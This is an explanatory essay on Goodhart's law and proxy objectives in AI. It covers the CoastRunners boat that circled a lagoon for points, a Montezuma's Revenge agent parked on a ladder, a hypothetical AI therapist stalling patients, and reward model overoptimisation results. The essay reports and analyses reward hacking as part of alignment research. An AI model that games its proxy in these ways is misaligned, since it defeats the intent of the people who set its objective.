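# Alternatives to a single fixed objective for AI systems that optimise

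## What is a fixed objective, and what could replace it?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An optimising system searches for a way of acting that makes the number as large as possible. Different fields call the rule a reward function, a utility function or, with the sign reversed, a cost function. Designers normally choose the objective before the system starts work, and nothing that happens afterwards changes it.

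In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this arrangement the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. He traces the idea from Aristotle, who thought people deliberate about means and not ends, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth century. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Early AI researchers built on this framework, which economics, statistics and control theory also use.

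Problems begin when designers write the objective down. The true goal is what they want, whether or not anyone can express it as a formula. When no one can, the designers use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the true goal.

An AI system can score well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. In the video game CoastRunners, the aim, as most people understand it, is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other players. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Researchers at the AI developer OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and they trained a system to maximise it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the result. The boat found an isolated lagoon and turned there in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time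 they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The true goal was to finish the race, and the score was a proxy for it. Researchers call what the boat did reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the true goal.

### How the search works

An optimising system needs a set of options, an objective that scores them and a procedure for finding options that score well. The essay *The ground of optimization* illustrates the procedure with a program that computes the square root of two. The options are all numbers x, and the objective is to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts from a guess of 1.0, where the slope of (x² − 2)² is −4. A negative slope means a slightly larger x gives a smaller value, so the program increases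 x slightly, to 1.004, and computes the slope again. After many steps it settles at about 1.414.

For the boat, the options are policies, which are rules for choosing actions, here which way to steer in each situation. OpenAI trained the system with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. During training, the system came across circling, which nobody had programmed. Circling collected more points than racing did, and the training procedure contained no information about the race that could have counted against circling.

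Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system searches for high-scoring outcomes. More training, more computing power and a larger set of options all raise it. Under light pressure, the boat might well have learned a clumsy policy that hit some targets on its way round the course, and the designers would have had no reason to doubt the score.

Some objectives need no proxy. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a designer can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all the rest. The queen needs no points because it matters only as a means of winning. Outside such small worlds, there may be infinitely many states to score, but designers can learn a reward function from people. They show people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer and fit a function that predicts the answers. Van Roy thinks this often works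 better than writing the function by hand, but the fitted function is still a proxy and remains open to reward hacking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

### Single, narrow and fixed

Critics of "a single fixed objective" often object to different things. An objective is single if it reduces to one number, narrow if that number depends on only a few features of the outcome, and fixed if nobody revises it once the system is running. The CoastRunners score had all three properties, but an objective can have some of them without the others.

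Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward, has a single but somewhat less narrow objective. As *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, its reward is the sum of forward speed multiplied by 1.5, a very small term for the effort of control, and a bonus for not falling over. A designer could add any number of terms and the objective would still be one number. If OpenAI had watched the boat circling and changed the reward to count only crossing the finish line, the objective would have stayed single and narrow but would no longer have been fixed.

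A designer who lists several objectives, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results still has a single objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to using a single reward function. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, explain what weighted sums leave out. Suppose a boat has three possible plans, scored for speed and for safety. One gets 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a balanced plan gets 4 and 4. If the weights add up to one, the balanced plan always scores 4 and at least one of the extreme plans scores 5 or more, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced plan. A rule that judges each plan by its worse score does select it. Vamplew and his co-authors also say that no single number can, in general, represent strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break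 ties.

They were replying to the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They argued that a system that keeps its objectives separate can learn about all of them at once, including those that carry little weight today, and so can adapt quickly when people's priorities shift. If a system has only ever received the total, it has no record of the separate objectives to draw on. So the three properties are distinct, but giving up one can make it easier to give up another.

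An objective is narrow because of what it leaves out. The score in CoastRunners did not depend on fire, collisions or direction of travel. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes one remedy, which is to describe the desired outcome in many redundant ways, so that the parts together over-specify it. Another remedy is to work with the whole outcome, meaning the entire resulting state of the world or the whole course of events that leads to it. The designers then supply an exemplar, which is one or more examples of a good outcome, and a distance measure, which is a rule for calculating how far one outcome is from another. For the boat, the exemplar could be a recording of a well-sailed race.

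To avoid a fixed objective, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective and learn about it from people. *The Specification Trap* (2025) calls such machines' deference to human correction a genuine improvement, but argues that they still optimise against a fixed model of human preferences, with the uncertainty as one of its parameters.

### Target states and success metrics

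The word "goal" has two meanings. It can mean a target state, a condition of the world that a system's actions lead towards, such as a boat having crossed the finish line. It can also mean a success metric, a quantity that measures how well things are going, such as points. The two can differ in a trained system. In CoastRunners, the success metric was points, and the policy's target state was a boat looping in a lagoon.

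A designer can express the same wish, such as finishing a boat race, as a target state or as a metric. The target state is a test that a situation in the game passes if the boat has crossed the line and fails otherwise. To turn it into a metric, the designer must also choose how to score the boat. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes two usual methods, a reward only on reaching the goal or a constant penalty at every step until then. Both favour finishing, but they can treat speed differently. Under a penalty of 1 per step, a boat that finishes in 100 steps scores −100 and one that takes 200 scores −200. Under a single reward of 1 at the line, both boats score 1, so the metric doesn't favour the faster boat unless the designer also discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1 percent per step, the faster boat's reward is worth about 0.37 and the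 slower one's about 0.13.

In continuous space a system will almost never reach a target state exactly, so designers count states close to the target as successes. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the distance between the current state and the goal is below a small margin, and 0 otherwise. The formula compares only selected features of the state, so if only a robot's horizontal position matters, its height is ignored. The distance measure turns the target state back into a score, and selecting features makes the objective narrow again.

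Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences, which can differ in structure but mean the same thing. On their account, the utilities assigned to outcomes are only the form of a goal, and its meaning is the ranking of policies they produce. For example, doubling the utility of every outcome and adding ten changes the numbers but not the ranking.

Other changes that look just as harmless alter the meaning. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself every time she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no reward for slowing down, she can earn the most by getting slower and then faster again for ever. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out a solution in 1999, which is to subtract as much reward when she slows down as she gains when she improves by the same amount, so that returning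 to an earlier time earns her nothing overall. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains the boat's behaviour in the same way, saying that the points along the track were a reward for progress and changed which policy was best. Each lap of the lagoon earned points that were never taken away.

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function of the usual type, in which each reward depends only on the current state and action. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and proved that some tasks have no such reward function. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and may switch off the light in each. Every policy is equally acceptable except switching off both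 lights. If switching off either light alone leaves the total reward unchanged, then switching off both does too, and the forbidden policy ties with the rest. The designer can penalise switching off each light, which ranks the forbidden policy last, but then the acceptable policies are no longer equal.

A different attraction of thinking in target states is that we can ask how near the world is to the goal. The essay *On Goal-Models* suggests treating a goal as a model of how the world should be, much like a system's model of how the world is. It calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score any possible world, but usually by a few simple features. A model of the desired world is "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows how the parts should fit together and can keep working towards that, but might be unable to score how far some other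 cathedral falls short. The essay presents the idea as unfinished, and anyone who has to program a distance measure faces the same difficulty as the architect.

### Measuring distance between behaviours

Several alternatives compare probability distributions instead of single states. These distributions describe how a system tends to behave, or how often each kind of outcome occurs. Comparing them requires a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

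Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human players of CoastRunners finish the race 90 percent of the time and circle in the lagoon 10 percent of the time, while a trained policy does each half the time. Dividing the policy's probability of each outcome by the players' gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for finishing and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for circling. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are about −0.85 and 2.32. Their average, weighted by how often the policy produces each outcome, is about 0.74 bits.

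A policy that matched the players exactly would score 0, and one that always circled would score about 3.3. If the players never circled, any policy that sometimes circled would have an infinite divergence from them. The KL divergence also depends on the order of comparison, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. Measuring how far the players are from the half-and-half policy gives about 0.53, not 0.74.

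*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes systems that pursue a proxy while staying close to a reference behaviour. The KL divergence is one way to measure that closeness, so a designer can use it to limit how far a system departs from the reference.

### The kinds of alternative

Some of the proposals below change the objective. Others keep it and change how hard, or how freely, the system pursues it.

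- A system can compare whole outcomes with an exemplar and choose the actions that lead to the nearest one.
- It can match a target distribution, a statement of how probable each outcome should be, without looking for a single best outcome.
- Designers can keep it close to a base policy, a trusted way of acting such as imitating people.
- They can penalise it for changing the world relative to a baseline state, for example the world as it was when the system started.
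- It can aim for an outcome that is good enough and stop there.
- People can revise the objective, or let the system learn a better one, as its failures come to light.

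## Why does optimising a proxy eventually damage the goal?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banks. In the early 1970s many of them set targets for the amount of money in the economy, which they hoped would be easier to manage than inflation, their real concern. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he said that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

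Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation rather than a theory, but other people took it seriously. The now popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who restated it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither version explains why the relationship breaks or whether this harms the goal. A measure can become a poor guide while the goal still improves. For example, drilling pupils for an exam may make the results less informative but still teach the pupils something. The claim that optimising a proxy eventually leaves the true goal worse off than before is stronger and needs further assumptions.

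### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often operate together.

Regressional failure comes from random error. Suppose an employer hires the applicants who score highest on a test. Each score is the applicant's ability plus luck, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Applicants who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points above average in ability. The higher the score, the larger the expected gap. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because it arises with any inexact measure.

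Extremal failure happens when a search moves into conditions unlike those in which people checked the proxy. Near the ground, wind speed generally rises with height, so an engineer might use height as a proxy for wind. The relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects, so an engineer who chose the greatest height available would leave the region where the rule held. Simplified formulas fail in a similar way, since a term too small to notice in ordinary data can dominate at the extremes.

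In causal failure, acting on the proxy changes its relationship with the goal. A planner may use an accurate map of wind speeds to build windmills where the wind is strongest. If there are enough windmills, they alter the wind and the map no longer applies, even though the measurements were correct and the planner understood how wind drives a windmill.

Adversarial failure involves someone else with different aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward. In the story, the scheme ended with more cobras than before. The reappearing targets in the CoastRunners lagoon similarly provided a renewable source of reward.

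### The optimiser's curse

Random error does more harm when a search covers many options. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the term in 2006. An analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, and so should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though none of the estimates was biased.

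The bias comes from picking the option with the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to come top if its error is positive. More optimisation pressure, in the form of a wider search, makes the bias larger even if the individual estimates are as accurate as before. With 10 worthless options the highest estimate averages about 1.5, with 100 about 2.5 and with 1,000 about 3.2.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that an optimiser's decisions need not be bad, even though the estimate of what they will achieve is too optimistic. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

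Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times out of ten, one of the losing actions gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting high estimates downwards, by more when they are less reliable. The Arbital entry argues that this requires knowing how reliable each estimate is, and that a wide enough search will find the options for which that judgement is wrong.

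The same reasoning applies to an AI system that optimises a proxy that is right on average. The system will tend to find outcomes that the proxy overrates, and a more powerful system will find more of them. This happens even if the system isn't trying to cheat, because overrated outcomes are common among those with the highest scores. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse".

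Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample that Garrabrant pointed out. Suppose two quantities are positively correlated, both follow bell curves, and we can see only one of them. Picking the case with the highest visible value is the best way to get a high hidden value, and the hidden value will probably be very high. So random error can make the option that scores best on the proxy much less valuable than its score suggests without making it a bad choice. This depends on how common very large errors are.

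### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do damage without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective depends on only some of the things people care about.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value, and people's true utility rises whenever any feature rises. The cost of a state also rises with each feature, and the robot can reach only the states that fit within a fixed budget. The designers give the robot a proxy that rises with the features it covers but leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world gradually, by any route that brings the proxy closer and closer to its highest achievable value.

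Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated optimising the proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two features they used as the proxy.

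The best use of the budget sets all four features to 5, for a total of 20. If the lowest possible value is 0, a system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality will raise each of those to about 7.07 and set the other two to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the robot has settled but community well-being is still slightly above its minimum. The robot could lower well-being a little without changing the proxy score, which doesn't depend on well-being. This would free resources that the robot could use to increase advertising revenue, which would raise the proxy score. A higher score was therefore still possible, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had settled. The same argument works for every other missing feature.

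The proof relies on the features competing for the same limited resources. If well-being used none of the resources needed for revenue, lowering it would free nothing useful and the robot would have no reason to lower it. Resource use must also change smoothly as the features change, so that freeing even a small amount allows a small increase in another feature.

This theorem alone doesn't establish that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be suboptimal, since the missing features might matter very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that whether an incomplete objective is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

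Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness to connect the missing features with harm. Roughly, it means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is undesirable. More exactly, for any level of utility, the states within the resource limit that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. This definition ignores the features' lowest possible values.

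They prove that compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in a particular sense. For any level of utility, however low, if a feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility to that level or below.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect optimising a proxy to eventually damage the goal when returns diminish, so that each further unit of a feature either adds less utility or takes more resources than the one before. Trading some diversity for revenue may be worthwhile at first, but the robot keeps making such trades after they stop being worthwhile.

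### A two-feature example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tests these ideas on an example small enough to check by hand. The world has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and neither can fall below 0. The true value of a state is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources it uses. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

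The best state divides the budget equally, so each feature uses 10. Because 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10, that state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true value of 6.64. A system that maximises the proxy, happiness, instead reduces beauty to 0, which still uses 1, and puts the remaining 19 into happiness. It reaches about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. This state uses 16 of the 20 units in the budget, leaving 4. One possible route is to use those 4 units on happiness first and then give up beauty one unit at a time.

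| Beauty (y) | Highest affordable happiness (x) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Using the spare budget brings the world close to the best possible state. After that, every trade of beauty for happiness makes the world worse. Reducing beauty from 3 to 2 raises happiness by about 0.42, and giving up the last unit of beauty raises it by only 0.08, but the proxy rises each time. The system ends 1.75 below the starting value.

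Suppose instead that the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, and that the true goal, proxy and budget are unchanged. The system ends in the same place as before, with a true value of 4.25, but this is now a gain of 0.25. The starting state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the budget of 20, leaving far more unused than (3, 3) does. Optimising even a crude proxy uses enough of that surplus to make up for the lost beauty.

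Neth separates these comparisons with two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the state the proxy leads to is than the best achievable state, here about 2.4 from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is how much worse it is than the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal loss is also how much would be gained by discovering the true goal and maximising that instead.

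The theorem about missing features also covers proxies that correlate with the goal but share no features with it. Suppose that only happiness matters, but the designers use beauty as the proxy because the two have usually risen together. Under the same budget, maximising beauty drives happiness to 0. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

### When is the result a loss?

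The two-feature example meets the compactness condition, but optimising the proxy from (2, 2) does no harm because beauty cannot fall below 0. If the minimum were −1, optimising the proxy would lead to about (4.29, −1), with a true value of 3.29, which is worse than staying at (2, 2). Compactness therefore guarantees harm only if the features missing from the proxy can fall far enough, and in practice they may not. Neth concludes that in this respect the condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail. NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the original paper, published a review with a similar reading of the theorem, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist.

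Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, if utility can never fall below 0, then every state within the resource limits has a utility of at least 0. The compactness condition does not include the features' minimum values, so these states include ones with less and less beauty, and the set is unbounded and therefore not compact.

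Neth shows why this is a problem by replacing x + y with a sigmoid function of x + y, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve preserves the ranking of states, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still leads from (3, 3) to a worse state. Compactness now fails, although the damage is of the same kind. It seems reasonable to think there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth notes that unbounded utilities cause separate problems for decisions under uncertainty.

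Compactness correctly excludes some harmless cases. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y adds 1 to the true value, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value.

Neth proposes two replacements. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best achievable state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. The proxy's optimum has all the missing features at their minimum, so it can't be one of the best states. The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

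Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. A fair settlement would normally give something to at least one of the people who had no representative. But the condition can fail. In one of his examples, the missing feature takes so many resources for what it contributes that the best achievable state has none of it, so leaving it out of the proxy does no harm.

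Minimal Balance assumes very little about value. It requires only that some states are best, without exact utilities or a complete ranking of states. But it shows only that optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. This holds even when the world starts at (2, 2), where optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. If so, a system that settles at the proxy's optimum must leave the world worse off than it was. The best achievable state without beauty is worth 4.25, so the condition holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, so the change to the sigmoid function does not affect it.

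Neth describes an academic department that counts publications as a proxy for successful research. At first, counting them may encourage useful work, but later the department floods journals with variations on the same paper. Actual Balance applies if the department's current papers have some significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it already includes the judgement that losing the missing feature would be worse than leaving things as they are. The theorem adds that an unrestrained optimiser will cause that loss. The argument is only as strong as the judgement about the feature. That judgement seems easy to accept for the significance of research, but harder for a feature that contributes little today. Neth thinks the condition is often plausible because the present world is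 at least somewhat well-rounded, and there may be good reasons for the way things are that nobody has measured.

All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there or what happens on the way. From (2, 2), a system might first spend the whole spare budget on happiness and reach (4, 2), where true value is 6, before true value falls to 4.25. Another system might give up beauty first, so that true value falls immediately. Even Actual Balance does not determine whether true value rises before it falls. Saying more would require an assumption about the route the system takes.

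The model also leaves out uncertainty, other people's actions and events unrelated to the optimiser. A system with little control over a feature the proxy omits may never drive that feature to its minimum. Neth grants all this, but he thinks it would be foolish to count on the proxy failing only after we are dead. He is particularly concerned about AI because training often applies a great deal of optimisation pressure and companies may use the resulting systems worldwide. He suggests changing the proxy over time or stopping once things get worse.

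### Means treated as ends

A proxy can also reward the wrong things, especially when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. People comparing stretches of behaviour consider both the reward in each and what it is likely to lead to. Reward learning from comparisons usually assumes that they consider only the reward, so the learned function also rewards steps that are merely useful for reaching something else.

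Even a small error of this kind can have severe results. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned function instead gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, staying there for ever earns 1 per step under that function, while continuing to the goal earns only about 0.21. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average in this world.

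A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained a system on a reward function learned from people, and the system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy says a possible fix is to model each choice a person makes as depending on both the reward so far and the reward they expect later, and to learn the two separately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate them perfectly.

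Their proof that a slight confusion is enough covers only the three-state world. They expect the problem to arise more widely when the system can visit the most rewarding states only rarely and can linger at a useful but unrewarding step on the way. They give the example of an imaginary AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extends the time. A therapist that had learned to value the short exercises for their own sake might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would no longer need it and would bring it no further reward.

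## How hard can a proxy be pushed before it does harm?

Optimising a proxy can improve results on the true goal for a long time before it does any damage. How long depends on the errors in the proxy, especially on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show this with a simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Each option has a true value, and its proxy score is that value plus an error. The system keeps only the options whose scores pass a threshold, so a higher threshold represents more optimisation pressure.

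### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution covers its extreme values. A bell curve has a thin tail. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 is about 10²² times rarer than one above 1. A power law has a heavy tail. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x^2.5, an error above 10 is only about 300 times rarer than one above 1.

Suppose true values run from 0 for a worthless option to 1 for an excellent one, and the errors are independent of the true values. To pass a threshold of 10, the excellent option needs an error of at least 9 and the worthless one an error of at least 10. The table shows the excellent option's chance of passing divided by the worthless one's. The exponential distribution, here with an average of 1, has a tail between the other two in heaviness.

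| Threshold | Bell-curve errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If a proxy's errors follow a bell curve, raising the score threshold increasingly favours excellent options. With exponential errors, their advantage is the same at every threshold, so raising it further neither helps nor does harm. With power-law errors, their advantage shrinks towards nothing as the threshold rises. Almost every option that passes a very high threshold does so because of an enormous error, and the average true value of the selected options falls to what a random choice would give.

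El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated a power-law case in which the errors were 1/256 as spread out as the true values, so the correlation between proxy and goal was above 0.9999. As the proxy score required for selection rose, the expected true value climbed close to its maximum, then dropped sharply to the average without any selection.

Goodhart's law is called weak when optimising the proxy further doesn't help the true goal, and strong when it does harm, so that among the top-scoring options a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value. The weak law arises when the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution, and the strong law when they follow a power law.

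A high correlation between proxy and goal gives less protection than it seems to. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a system should be. With a correlation of 0.9, it should keep about half of the options. With 0.99, it can narrow them to the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits are less strict when true values also have a heavy tail. If their tail is heavier than that of the errors, the highest scores mostly belong to excellent options, and the proxy becomes more reliable as the system selects more strictly. In one example where the errors had the heavier tail, the decline began only when the system kept about one option in four million.

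If a proxy's errors are unrelated to true value, selecting by the proxy does at least as well, on average, as choosing at random. Whatever the shape of the error distribution's tail, a better option needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. This limits the harm, but the harm can still be large if a random option is much worse than the present situation, as a random set of instructions for a power station would be.

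### Errors that favour bad options

Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the errors are related to the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of true value, but very large errors are more common among worse options. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

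El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users slowly come to like whatever it has shown them. The proxy is a test of user satisfaction that greatly underestimates this effect. They scored 100,000 versions of the system and found a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and true satisfaction. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version available had a true score of 56,539. They consider this suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, since both the simulated user and the simulated system are very simple.

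Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to true value. They also redefine the cases by what happens to the true goal as pressure increases:

- In the benign case, the proxy gradually stops distinguishing between the top-scoring options, but the true goal still rises to its maximum.
- In the weak case, the expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
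- In the strong case, the expected true value falls to its minimum.

By these definitions the power-law example above is only weak, because the true value falls to its average and not to its minimum.

When true values and errors both follow bell curves, raising the threshold on the proxy score usually keeps raising the average true value of the selected options. Suppose true values have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.25. If the two are unrelated, the average true value is about 0.8 times the threshold once the threshold is high. If better options also tend to have larger errors, with a covariance of 0.3, the figure is about 0.7, because error makes up more of a high score. With a covariance of −0.2, it is about 0.94.

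The result requires true values to vary more than errors do. If the errors instead have a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with true value, they are large and mostly raise the scores of bad options. The same formula then gives a true value of −0.25 times the threshold. True value therefore falls as the pressure rises, so a thin tail alone doesn't make a proxy safe.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which true values average 1 and the largest errors occur mainly among options worth almost nothing. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the expected true value is roughly 1/100. With a somewhat lighter tail of errors, it is roughly 1/1,000. The lighter tail makes the expected true value fall faster here because only options even closer to worthless produce errors that large. When errors are unrelated to true value, a lighter tail has the opposite effect.

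Designers can't easily tell which case applies to them, because measuring a proxy's errors requires knowing the true goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They argue that the conditions for a better result are narrow, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise. Not knowing which case applies justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the worst case is common. Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend finding out by measuring which kinds of task have heavy-tailed proxies.

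### Measurements on language models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model (a reward function learned from people's preferences) as the true goal. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against these proxies, and scored the results with the original reward model.

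"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. When the method was to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true score followed the curve d(a − bd), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed d(a − b log d).

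Both curves rise and then fall. On the first, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence that gives the peak. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline gentler.

OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarising, its researchers could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. A nat is the equivalent of a bit when using natural logarithms instead of base 2, and 10 nats are about 14.4 bits. Keeping the best of n answers produces a divergence of roughly the natural logarithm of n, minus 1, so reaching 10 nats with this method would take about 60,000 answers to each question.

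Much lighter optimisation was already useful. For WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, using a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, with a divergence from the original model of only about 3.2 nats.

These numbers come from the models of the time, and OpenAI expected better reward models to move the turning point. The numbers also don't account for the ways human preferences can fail to reflect what people care about, because the "true" score came from something the researchers could measure.

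### Why the true reward turns, and when to stop

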